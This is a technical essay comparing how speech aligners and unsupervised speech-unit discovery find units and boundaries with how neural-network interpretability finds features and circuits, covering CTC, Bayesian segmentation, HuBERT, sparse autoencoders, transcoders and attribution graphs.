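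This has to happen in stages, since the program needs an alignment before it can tell which frames belong to "t". *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current MFA learns plain sounds from 10,000 utterances of read speech, moves to triphones with 20,000, and then adjusts for individual speakers. The MFA adds spontaneous and noisier recordings only later, because errors in an early alignment can carry over into everything built on it.

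MFA can revise its pronunciations in a similar way. Optional rules generate variants of each word, such as "water" with the quick American "t", and training drops those that never appear in the aligned recordings. For models with MFA's own set of sounds, this reduced the average error in placing sound boundaries from 13.8 to 12.9 ms on Buckeye, a collection of American conversations, but increased it from 11.9 to 13.1 ms on TIMIT, a collection of read sentences. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that the smaller collections gave too little evidence for choosing between variants.

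These refinements are the closest parallel in speech recognition to finding new units in interpretability, because the program changes its inventory of units as well as the boundaries between them. However, it relies heavily on people, who supply the list of basic sounds and a dictionary that spells out each word in those sounds.

### A speech recogniser that read handwriting

By the early 1990s, HMMs worked well on limited tasks. Juang and Rabiner report 96% word accuracy for several systems on continuous speech from unfamiliar speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a somewhat restricted grammar. The next question was whether the method depended on anything particular to speech.

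Starner, Makhoul and colleagues at the company BBN tested this in *On-Line Cursive Handwriting Recognition Using Speech Recognition Methods* (1994) by giving BBN's speech recogniser, BYBLOS, joined handwriting from an electronic pen. They left the recogniser unmodified and replaced the sound input with the changing direction of the pen. The recogniser represented each character as a chain of seven states. The pen recorded nothing while it was off the paper, so the researchers joined the end of each stroke to the start of the next with a straight line. This turned a whole sentence into one continuous stroke, with no gaps between words.

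People writing in joined script usually go back to dot an "i" or cross a "t" after finishing the word, so the evidence for such a letter appears in two places. Starner and colleagues had to invent a "backspace" character to represent the pen's movement back, but nobody marked where any character began or ended.

In the first experiment, one person wrote 381 sentences for training and 94 for testing, with a vocabulary of 3,050 words. The recogniser misread 1.1% of words, about ten in all. That error rate depended on context, which came from letter models that accounted for neighbouring letters and from a grammar, meaning statistics on which words tend to follow one another.

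| | Words misread |
|---|---|
| Letter context, no grammar | 4.2% |
| Grammar, no letter context | 2.2% |
| Both | 1.1% |

A harder experiment used sentences from *The Wall Street Journal* and a vocabulary of 25,595 words. Starner and colleagues added a few measurements of the pen's movement and trained a separate recogniser for each of six writers, using about 400 sentences each. The average error was 4.2%. They also tested one writer without the grammar, and errors were about four times as high.

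These results are strong evidence that a program can learn to read joined writing without anyone cutting up its training data. The evidence that it found the boundaries between letters is weaker, because Starner and colleagues counted wrong words and characters but never checked where the program placed the boundaries. With a good grammar, a program can often read the right word even if it places an "r" slightly wrong. The experiments also used each writer's own samples, which made the task easier than reading a stranger's handwriting.

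### Summing over alignments with a neural network

An HMM models how the states produce the signal, while a neural network usually estimates a label from the signal. Before 2006, neural networks needed a correct label for every frame, which researchers often got from an HMM's forced alignment. In *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006), the network learns directly from recordings and transcripts instead.

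With connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network gives a probability at every frame to each possible label and to an extra "blank", which means no label. A path is a sequence with one label or blank for each frame, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. To turn a path into a transcript, the program merges adjacent repeats of a label and then removes the blanks. If a dash stands for a blank, the paths "a–ab–" and "–aa––abb" both give "aab". The blank resembles the "nil" in the OUTSEG handwriting system, except that CTC requires a blank only between two copies of the same label.

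The loss adds up all the paths that give the correct transcript:

loss = −log ( sum of the probabilities of all paths that give the transcript )

A version of the forward algorithm calculates this sum, and a matching backward pass finds how much each frame contributed. The probabilities at each frame add up to one, which guards against the collapse problem.

Graves and colleagues tested CTC on TIMIT, where the task was to transcribe sentences into 61 speech sounds. The error rate is the number of corrections needed, divided by the length of the correct transcript.

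| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| HMM with plain sounds | 38.9% |
| HMM with sounds in context | 35.2% |
| Neural network trained on forced alignments | 33.8% |
| Same, balanced between long and short sounds | 31.6% |
| CTC, reading off the likeliest label at each frame | 31.5% |
| CTC, searching for the likeliest transcript | 30.5% |

The neural networks in the last four rows had nearly the same design, so the comparison is mostly between training methods. CTC did at least as well as training on boundaries from an HMM, and clearly better with the fuller search. Its outputs looked odd because they were blank nearly all the time, with a brief spike for each sound. Graves and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because boundaries in speech are often ambiguous and finding them is "a waste of modelling effort" if only the transcript matters.

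### How a correct transcript can hide wrong boundaries

*Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney, 2021) explains where the spikes come from. It shows that a network can bring the CTC loss to zero by putting all its probability on any one path that gives the transcript, whether the label covers the whole sound or a single frame. The loss can therefore be zero even when the boundaries are badly wrong, which makes this an identifiability problem of the kind described for sparse dictionaries. Something other than the loss has to determine which path the network learns.

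Zeyer and colleagues give the example of a 16-frame recording that contains one label. The first four frames sound like silence, the next eight sound like the label, and the last four sound like silence again. The label can start and end at any frame, so 136 paths give the right transcript. An untrained network assigns them all the same probability. Averaging over these paths shows how many frames of each kind are assigned to the blank and how many to the label.

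| | Frames that sound like silence | Frames that sound like the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the blank | 5.94 | 4.06 | 10 |
| Go to the label | 2.06 | 3.94 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 16 |

CTC training adjusts the probability of each label given the sound, so it compares labels within each column. The blank's share of the eight frames that sound like the label is 51%, so the first training step makes the blank more likely even there, which raises its share again at the next step. Zeyer and colleagues prove that a simple network that judges each frame on its own never recovers. It ends up choosing the blank everywhere and gets every transcript wrong, although some settings of the network would make no errors.

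HMM training adjusts the probability of each sound given the label, so the proportions within each row matter. Of the six frames that go to the label, 66% sound like the label, and of the ten that go to the blank, 59% sound like silence. Both are above half, so the first step strengthens the correct pairing, as it did in the A–B example when training started at 0.5. Zeyer and colleagues confirm that an HMM-like model with a flat start reaches the accurate boundaries in this case.

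A larger network trained with CTC can avoid the simple network's failure without finding the boundaries. If it can use the whole recording, it can learn to produce a perfect transcript by outputting the label at one frame and the blank at all the others. In a test with three labels, a network of this kind learned every transcript, and its outputs tended to become spikes once recordings were longer than about 20 frames.

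Dividing each output by how often the network produces that label on average removes the blank's initial advantage. With this change, even the simple network learned the accurate boundaries. But the change improves timing by adding a preference that the transcripts do not contain, and Zeyer and colleagues note that good transcription may not need it.

### Measuring the boundaries directly

Large modern recognisers can also transcribe speech well without timing words accurately. Rousso and colleagues compared MFA with two of them, MMS from Meta and WhisperX, which adds word times to the output of OpenAI's Whisper. Both transcribe speech better than HMM systems. Yet on TIMIT, MFA placed 73% of word boundaries within 25 ms of where people had put them, compared with 53% for WhisperX and 44% for MMS.

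McAuliffe and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer MFA and added Nvidia's NeMo. The three systems compared with MFA in this table all get their word times from networks trained with CTC. The figures are average errors in milliseconds.

| | TIMIT | Buckeye |
|---|---|---|
| MFA 3.0 | 20 | 22 |
| MMS | 43 | 50 |
| NeMo | 78 | 89 |
| WhisperX | 110 | 111 |

The size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. Rousso and colleagues found an average error of only 34 ms for WhisperX on TIMIT, but they measured the ends of words and left out words that WhisperX had misrecognised. McAuliffe and colleagues measured the starts. MFA did better than WhisperX on TIMIT by either method.

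The spikes account for much of the error. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, examined the output of MMS for 11,025 words whose boundaries people had marked. In a typical word, 67% of the frames were blank, the first letter appeared 33 ms after the word started, and the last letter finished 26 ms before the word ended. An aligner that reads boundaries from these spikes makes words too short and puts silence between them. Zolkepli found such gaps at more than 99.9% of word boundaries in a published collection of Malaysian speech. Among the gaps long enough to count as pauses, another program detected speech at the midpoint of at least 85%.

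Whether this matters depends on the use. *CTC-TTS* (2026) uses CTC alignments to train a system that speaks text aloud, and needs them only to match groups of sounds with roughly the right stretch of a recording. But *Segmentation-free Goodness of Pronunciation* (2025) considers ordinary CTC alignments unsuitable for scoring a learner's pronunciation of each sound. HMM aligners also have weaknesses. Vaidya, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *FuseAlign* that these aligners look for one best path through the entire recording, so a mistake in the transcript can displace the words around it.

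Neural networks can place boundaries well if their training rewards it. One approach is to train them on the output of an HMM aligner. *LLM-ForcedAligner* (2026) trains a language model mostly on word times produced by MFA. Zolkepli warns that a network trained this way can at best match its teacher, but FuseAlign seems to have done better. It learned from an older HMM aligner's labels, correcting them during training, and outperformed every other aligner that Vaidya and colleagues tested.

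Zolkepli instead trained Whisper on 47 hours of speech in 87 languages, using only boundaries placed by people. The model's average error on TIMIT was 11.6 ms, compared with 18.2 ms for the best published system under the same test. On real telephone calls it was 16.0 ms, compared with 36.5 ms for MFA. A neural network can therefore time words more precisely than an HMM, so CTC aligners are inaccurate because of what they learned to do.

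Human transcribers don't always agree on boundaries either. Zolkepli cites a study in which four Buckeye transcribers chose exactly the same point for 43% of word boundaries and differed by 26 ms on average. Once an aligner's error is smaller than that, a better score may only mean closer agreement with one annotator's habits. But the human marks are accurate enough to reveal that an aligner starts nearly every word late, which a count of transcription errors would not. Researchers who divide up a neural network have no such marks. Judging their units only by how well the resulting circuit reproduces the network's output is like checking a CTC aligner by reading its transcripts, which can be correct even when the boundaries are wrong.

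## Finding speech units without transcripts

Some researchers work only from recordings, because they study unwritten languages or how infants learn to pick out words. Their programs have to find both the units and the boundaries between them. This task is much closer to the problem in neural network interpretability than ordinary speech recognition is.

When the transcript placed unit A before unit B in the recording 1 1 2 2, Baum–Welch re-estimation learned that A produces 1s and B produces 2s, even though both units started with a 0.5 probability of producing a 1. If there is no transcript and the orders AB and BA are equally likely, there are six alignments (three boundaries for each order), and with the same starting values they are all equally probable. Frame 2 belongs to A with probability two thirds if A comes first and one third if B comes first, which averages to one half. The other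 three frames also average to one half. A therefore has, on average, one frame containing 1 and one containing 2, so the new estimate of P(1 | A) is again 0.5, and further repetitions won't change it.

A small nudge breaks the tie. If A starts at 0.51 and B at 0.49, one round moves them to about 0.52 and 0.48, and A eventually ends up with all the 1s. If the nudge goes the other way, B ends up with them. The two results fit the recording equally well. Swapping the labels is harmless to someone who only wants to know that there are two sounds, but someone writing down what the speaker said would get a different word.

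Text in the same language can sometimes settle which label is which, even if it is unrelated to the recordings. If A comes before B in 70% of written words, the program can match its labels to the more common order. The general limit, according to *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition* (2026), is that no amount of unmatched speech and text can distinguish two labels if replacing one with the other leaves the probabilities of label sequences unchanged. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026) compares the task to deciphering an unknown script. It cites a proof by Wang and colleagues (2023) that the match between sounds and text is identifiable if the language meets mild conditions and the syllable boundaries are already known. Because it requires known boundaries, the proof leaves the segmentation half of Sayre's paradox unsolved.

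### Why fit alone is not enough

Without any text, the program also has to decide how many units there are and how long they are. It can't do this by choosing the units that make the data most probable. Suppose a child hears two utterances, "thedog" and "thecat", with no pauses inside them. One account has three words, "the" with probability 1/2 and "dog" and "cat" with probability 1/4 each. An utterance ends after any word with probability 1/2, so each utterance has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/32. Another account treats each utterance as one long word with a probability of 1/2. The second account fits far better because it gives no probability to things the child never heard, such as "dogthe".

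Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2009), in *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation*, show that this happens with any collection of utterances, for several common models. Their remedy is a Bayesian prior, which assigns each account a probability before any data come in. In their simplest model, the probability of the next word depends on the words so far:

P(next word is w) = (n_w + α P₀(w)) / (n + α)

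Here n is the number of words so far, n_w is how many of them were w, and P₀(w) is the probability of generating w from scratch, one sound at a time. P₀ shrinks with every added sound, so a long new word is less likely than a repeat of an old one. A larger α makes new words more likely. The prior gives higher probability to a small vocabulary of short words that recur often.

Goldwater and colleagues tested the model on 9,790 utterances addressed to children between 13 and 23 months old. The input was a string of symbols for speech sounds, with pauses marked but no gaps between words, so the model only had to find the words. Its F-score, which combines the share of its words that were right with the share of real words it found, was 53.8%. Of the boundaries it proposed, 92% were correct, but it found only 62% of the real ones. It treated common phrases such as "what's that" and "do you" as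 single words.

The cause was the model's assumption that each word is independent of the one before. "That" makes up 2.4% of all words but 46% of those that follow "what's", so the pair occurs about 19 times as often as independence predicts. The model can capture this only by storing "what'sthat" as a word. Adding the entry lowers the probability of the segmentation once, through P₀, but raises it at each of the pair's 263 occurrences. Goldwater and colleagues then built the true vocabulary into P₀, so that even the most likely wrong word was about 100,000 times less probable than a true one. Merged phrases still made up 13% of the vocabulary the program found.

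Two earlier programs that also assumed independence had scored higher, about 68%, but only because their searches were worse. Under each program's own model, the segmentation with the merged phrases was more probable than the more accurate one it chose. Letting each word depend on the one before raised the F-score to 72.3%. When Goldwater and colleagues shuffled all the words at random, which makes independence true, the original model scored 95.6%.

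Learning units first and looking for the relations among them later is therefore risky. If the model of the data can't represent relations between units, it can build them into the units themselves. Much the same problem arose with the sparse dictionary that favored "red square" over "red" and "square", because its penalty didn't depend on which latents tend to occur together.

### Description length and the size of a unit

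Another way to penalise a large vocabulary is to measure how much space it takes up. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the best vocabulary is the one that gives the shortest total when someone writes down both the vocabulary and the data encoded with it. De Marcken's *The Unsupervised Acquisition of a Lexicon from Continuous Speech* gives the total as:

total length = |G| + sum over utterances u of −log₂ P_G(u)

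|G| is the length of the vocabulary in bits, and each utterance costs fewer bits the more probable the vocabulary makes it. As Goldwater and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that falls exponentially with the length of the vocabulary.

Suppose it takes 10 bits to refer to "water", 10 to refer to "melon" and 12 to refer to a new entry, "watermelon". Defining the new entry in terms of the old ones takes 20 bits once, and each use then saves 8. Ignoring small effects on the other codes, the new entry makes the total description shorter from the third use onward. So the length of the units depends partly on how much data there is. In a collection ten times the size, more phrases will occur often enough to be worth adding as entries, even though the language is the same.

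Some of those phrases will not be units of the language. "Scratching her nose" occurs five times in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of about a million words of English. In *Linguistic Structure as Composition and Perturbation*, de Marcken doubts that any program could learn the idiom "kicking the bucket" from such a text without also learning "scratching her nose". He concludes that whether even the idiom should count as a unit depends on the learning context and "not on the signal itself". A translation program needs to treat the idiom as a unit, but a speech recogniser can use the separate words.

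De Marcken's solution was to keep units of several sizes. The program stored "national football league" as three words, each made of smaller pieces, down to single letters. This limits the damage from a spurious entry such as "scratching her nose", which still contains "nose". On the Brown corpus without spaces or punctuation, 90.5% of the true words appeared somewhere in the resulting tree, and only 1.7% conflicted with its divisions. But the tree had about five times as many pieces as there were true words, which gave the program many chances to include each word, and nothing in the tree marked which pieces were the words.

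Results from real speech were rougher. In *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (1996), de Marcken reports a dictionary of 9,600 entries learned from 68,000 dictated sentences. It includes recognisable versions of "president" and "computer", and also "last year" and "Goldman-Sachs" as single entries. Many entries in a similar dictionary were gibberish. The program also relied on models of individual sounds that de Marcken had trained on speech segmented by hand.

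### Finding the sounds themselves

Lee and Glass (2012), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Acoustic Model Discovery*, removed that help too. Their program received only recordings from TIMIT, and it jointly found the boundaries, grouped the segments into units and learned an HMM for each unit. A segment could join an existing unit, with a probability proportional to the unit's current size times how well its HMM fitted the segment. It could also start a new unit, and a single setting of the prior controlled how readily this happened. To decide whether to keep a boundary, the program compared how well its current units fitted the sound as one segment and as two.

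A simple acoustic rule proposed the initial cuts for the search, much as over-segmentation does in handwriting. The rule found 87% of the true boundaries, but only half of its proposed cuts were correct. After the joint search, the program found 76% of the true boundaries, and 76% of its cuts were correct. Its F-score was 76.3%, compared with 70.8% for an earlier method that treated segmentation as a separate task.

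The program found 169 units, while the usual labels for TIMIT distinguish 48 sounds. Three of the units corresponded to the vowel in "cat", one of them before consonants like "t" and another before consonants like "n". Splitting a vowel this way seems to be an error only if the goal is one unit per sound. Without being told to, the program had found something like the triphones that engineers build into speech recognisers.

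More recent systems get their units from neural networks. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sorted short frames of sound into 100 clusters with k-means, which assigns each frame to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They then hid stretches of each recording and trained a network to predict the cluster labels of the hidden frames from the surrounding sound. Next they sorted the activations from one of the network's middle layers into 500 new clusters and trained a second network to predict the new labels.

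Hsu and colleagues measured how much knowing the cluster reduced uncertainty about the true speech sound. With 500 clusters, the reduction was 28% for clusters of the raw sound, 64% for clusters of the first network's activations and 70% for clusters of the second's. The first labels were poor but consistent, and predicting them from context forced the network to learn which sounds tend to occur together. The researchers also trained a network to predict labels only for frames that weren't hidden, which it could do without using context. After further training on transcribed speech, that network got 96% of words wrong, compared with 18% for one trained on the hidden frames.

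HuBERT's later units are clusters of a neural network's activations, so they are similar to the latents in a sparse dictionary. The main difference is that k-means assigns each frame to exactly one cluster instead of representing it as a combination of several latents.

### Whether the units match phonemes

A phoneme is a sound that can distinguish one word from another in a particular language. In *DiscoPhon*, Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026) tested how well discovered units match phonemes in twelve languages, using networks whose original training did not include those languages. The networks had up to ten hours of untranscribed speech in each language.

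In the easier version of the test, a system had 256 units, and the scoring program translated each unit into the phoneme it most often coincided with. The best system's error rate on the six main test languages was 62%, ranging from 41% for Basque to 96% for Mandarin. Most of the errors were extra phonemes, which appeared because the units often changed from one frame to the next. In the harder version, a system had one unit for each phoneme, plus one for silence. The lowest error rate was 120%, which is possible because extra phonemes count as errors. These results suggest that discovered units carry a good deal of information about phonemes but match them poorly.

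The gap between the two versions shows how much inventory size matters. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (Labrak, 2025) found that units tend to specialise in particular phonemes, and that a larger inventory gives each phoneme a more specific set of units. A larger inventory also improves some scores automatically. If every frame had its own unit, translating units into phonemes would give a perfect match, which is why Poli and colleagues fixed the number of units at 256.

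Fixing the number at the true count of phonemes raises a different problem, because even linguists find it hard to count a language's phonemes. The "t" in "top" comes with a puff of air and the "t" in "stop" doesn't. English speakers treat them as the same sound, so Poli and colleagues list one "t" for English, but they list two for Thai, where the puff of air can change the word. A recording of the two sounds is not enough to determine whether they are one phoneme or two, because that depends on whether listeners use the difference to tell words apart.

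Even when the word boundaries and the number of different words are known, clustering can group the segments wrongly. In *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) gave several clustering methods the true word boundaries in 4.5 hours of English and the true number of different words, 8,372. They scored each method on whether its clusters contained similar-sounding words and whether each word stayed in one cluster. K-means scored 40%, and a method that links similar segments in a graph scored 68%. K-means tends to make clusters of similar size, but a few words in any language are extremely common, so it split those words across many clusters.

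In *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering* (2025), the best vocabulary also used the true boundaries, yet the purity of its clusters stayed below 90%. The paper attributes this to the numbers that describe each segment rather than to the clustering. Both findings can be right, because a bad clustering method can miss distinctions that the description preserves, and even the best method can't recover those that the description has lost.

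### Joint search compared with fixed boundaries

If units and boundaries depend on each other, a program that estimates them together should do better than one that fixes the boundaries first. Malan, van Niekerk and Kamper (2025), in *Should Top-Down Clustering Affect Boundaries in Unsupervised Word Discovery?*, tested this with two programs that were otherwise very similar. The first placed a boundary wherever the sound changed sharply, by the measure of a HuBERT network, and then clustered the segments once. The second started with more boundaries than it needed and alternated between clustering the segments and choosing the boundaries that best suited the clusters. The cost it minimised was:

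cost = sum over segments of (length of segment × squared distance to the nearest cluster centre)

The formula has to include the length because otherwise, as Malan and colleagues note, a trivial segmentation always scores best. This is another form of the collapse problem.

The joint program found better vocabularies in four of five languages, but the simpler program placed boundaries better in just as many. The joint program also took four to five times as long on the larger collections. Its advantage was clearest when it started with too many wrong boundaries. In one test, Malan and colleagues gave it all the true word boundaries mixed with false ones. It raised the share of correct boundaries from 56% to 62% but lost 14% of the true ones. When they gave it only the true boundaries, it made them worse, because it could only merge words.

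Joint inference is therefore not always worthwhile. HuBERT's activations already change sharply at many word boundaries, so there may have been little left for the joint search to correct. Both programs also used the same imperfect clustering, and inaccurate units are a poor guide to where the boundaries should go. The same could happen in interpretability if researchers used a rough circuit to revise fairly good units.

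### What an interpreter has instead of a transcript

The table compares the two kinds of speech research with interpretability.

| | Supervised recognition | Unsupervised unit discovery | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers observe | Recordings and transcripts | Recordings, or text without spaces | Inputs, weights, activations and outputs |
| What is hidden | The boundaries between units | The units, their number and their boundaries | The units, their number and how they affect one another |
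| What anchors the answer | The transcript and an agreed list of units | A prior, a code length or a chosen number of clusters | The weights and outputs, plus a preference such as sparsity |
| How researchers check it | Against transcripts and hand-marked boundaries | Against words or phonemes that people have labelled | By changing a unit and comparing the effect with the prediction |

Unlike the other two, the interpreter has no known correct answers to check results against. Researchers who discover speech units can withhold the phoneme labels from the program and use them afterwards to score its output.

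In other respects the interpreter has much more to work with. A recording contains only the sound, not the process in the speaker's head that produced it, whereas an interpreter can read every weight in the network and change any activation in the middle of a calculation. Linguists test for phonemes by swapping one sound for another and asking a native speaker whether the word has changed. An interpreter can run a similar test by swapping one activation for another and checking whether the output changes. If no output ever changes, the difference between the two activations can be ignored, just as the puff of air can be in English. But the test doesn't show how to divide up the differences that do matter.

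The network's output is the closest thing interpretability researchers have to a transcript. Any account of the computation that predicts the wrong output is wrong somewhere, and researchers can get as many outputs as they like by running the network on more inputs. But a speech transcript, combined with a pronunciation dictionary, also gives the units in order, and the same units recur in many different words. A network's output gives only the result and none of the steps in between, like knowing which word someone said without knowing how to spell it.

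Suppose a layer holds two quantities, a and b, and the network outputs a + b. One researcher treats a and b as the units. Another uses the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, and explains the output as s. Both researchers predict the right output for every input. They also agree about interventions. For example, raising a by 1 raises both s and d by 1, so both predict that the output will rise by 1.

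Now suppose the next layer sets each of a and b to zero if it is negative, then adds them. The second researcher can still get every answer right, but has to work out a and b from s and d first. The weights show that the non-linear step acts on a and b separately, which is a good reason to prefer them as units. That reason still depends on preferring the simpler circuit, as in the coloured shapes example.

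## Features first, circuits second

Since 2020, most researchers who trace circuits have chosen their units first and then looked for the connections among them. Barez and colleagues date the modern form of this research to the "Circuits" programme of Olah and others, which described vision networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. Early studies often used neurons, attention heads and other built-in parts of the network as their units.

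### Attention heads as units

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI). The model scores every possible next word, and over many such sentences the right name scored an average of 3.56 higher than the wrong one.

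The researchers worked backwards from this gap. They replaced one head's contribution to the output with the contribution it makes when the sentence has three unrelated names, and measured how much the gap shrank. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, they used the same test to find which heads affect those heads, and so on towards the input.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including three main ones. At the second "John", the first group detects that the name has occurred before. The second carries this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the third less likely to copy "John". The third group copies the remaining name to the output.

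Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the gap, falling 0.46 short of the full model. But a smaller circuit that left out two of the seven groups of heads fell only 0.1 short, so this test could not determine which heads belong in the circuit. One of the omitted groups consists of backup heads. When the researchers removed the heads that normally copy the name, the backup heads copied it instead, so the gap shrank by only 5%.

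A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the whole network, and checks whether the two still agree. For some sets of heads, they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The circuit must therefore be missing something that the network can use.

The circuit still led to a useful prediction. If the network depends on detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the network incorrectly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

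Heads turned out to be too coarse as units. The heads that carry information to the end of the sentence send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by using sentences that changed one without the other, but their circuit still has only one node for each head. Some of the heads also belong to a type known for continuing repeated sequences, but here they supply a position. The circuit also leaves out the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer layer that apply a non-linear step at each position in the text, even though the network can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are removed. Studying the MLPs neuron by neuron would bring back the problem of polysemantic neurons.

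Olah had already argued in June 2022 that better units must come first. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so researchers can't interpret it without knowing what both activations represent. Olah concludes that they usually have to break activations into pieces they can understand independently. Olah considers this more important than finding larger modules. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, but one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". With the right features, each weight connects two of them and can be read by itself.

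This is a good reason to start with units, but not a reason to expect anyone to finish finding them before looking at the operations, since Olah also holds that variables get their meaning from the operations that use them.

### Circuits made of dictionary latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made Olah's order of work practical. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 latents were active at a typical position in the text, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents matched recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers used the SAE loss to choose the number of latents and how long to train, but they say they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents capture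 the model's computations.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, set out the second stage in full. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with separate dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They then rewrote each activation as a sum:

activation = active latents + constant offset + reconstruction error

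The error is whatever the SAE does not reconstruct, which is between 1% and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept it as a node in the graph, so the rewritten network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

Next they estimated how much each latent matters for a particular behaviour. To study grammar, for example, they compared "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measured the network's preference for "are" over "is". Call this preference m. The effect of a latent is the change in m when someone runs the network on the first phrase but sets that latent to its value on the second. Running the network again for every latent would take too long, so they used an estimate:

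effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to the latent) × (new value − old value)

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the latents. But the estimate assumes m changes at a constant rate as a latent changes. Suppose m stays at 0 until a latent reaches strength 1 and then rises as fast as the latent does. Moving the latent from 0 to 2 raises m by 1, yet the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. In this example the gradient is 1 at half of those points and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

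They kept the latents and error nodes whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, and chose the edges between them in a similar way. To test the result, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and calculated:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m with everything ablated) / (m for the whole network − m with everything ablated)

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the network's average performance. This is a weaker standard than mechanistic faithfulness, because a circuit can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the one the network uses.

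On held-out sentences, a circuit of latents with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. This comparison somewhat overstates the latents' advantage, because their circuits also contain error nodes, each of which is an entire vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes badly disrupted the network, so the circuit depends partly on information that the dictionaries did not capture.

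Circuits that a person can read in full explain less of the network's behavior. Marks and colleagues examined one for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of the clause about the managers, and the network uses them to carry that information to the end of the clause. The account is plausible, but the circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

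### Editing a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the latents could be used to change what a network does. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Because gender alone was enough to separate the two groups, the classifier largely learned to detect gender.

Their method, SHIFT, finds the circuit behind the classifier's answers, and a person then inspects each latent in it. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. They made these judgements from general text, without any examples of male nurses or female professors. The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set. A gender score near 50% is best, because it means the classifier's answers no longer indicate gender.

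| | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Removing 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The comparison with neurons is particularly informative because Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose those 55 neurons and still did worse than with features. They had to choose them that way because people could make sense of hardly any of the neurons.

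SHIFT's success is good evidence that the dictionaries separated gender from profession better than neurons did. It is weaker evidence that the latents are the network's own units. Removing the gender latents works as long as most of the information about gender is in one set of latents and most of the information about profession is in another, even if the network divides the information in each set into different units.

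### Transcoders

In circuits of SAE latents, the strength of an edge that passes through an MLP depends on the input. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two earlier latents. If b is 1, any increase in a raises the output by the same amount. If b is 0, increasing a from 0.3 to 0.8 does nothing. The edge from a has a strength of 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so averaging over many inputs gives a number that describes neither case.

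A transcoder avoids this by replacing the whole MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to predict the MLP's output y from its input x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The equations are almost the same as for an SAE, except that an SAE rebuilds the activation it was given. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. The direct effect of an earlier latent i on a later latent j at the same position in the text is:

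edge from i to j = z_i × (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of j)

Only the first factor, the strength of latent i, depends on the input. If the second factor is 0.3, latent i contributes 0.6 when its strength is 2 and 1.5 when its strength is 5. Researchers can therefore read a general connection from the weights and then see how much it matters on a particular input.

Transcoder latents don't seem harder to understand than SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

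With transcoders, the choice of units also depends slightly on the circuit. Like an SAE's loss, a transcoder's loss does not depend on later layers, but it does depend on the original MLP's weights, so the latents have to help predict one step of the computation. They can do this by a different mechanism from the MLP's.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to whole language models with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

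predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) z_k

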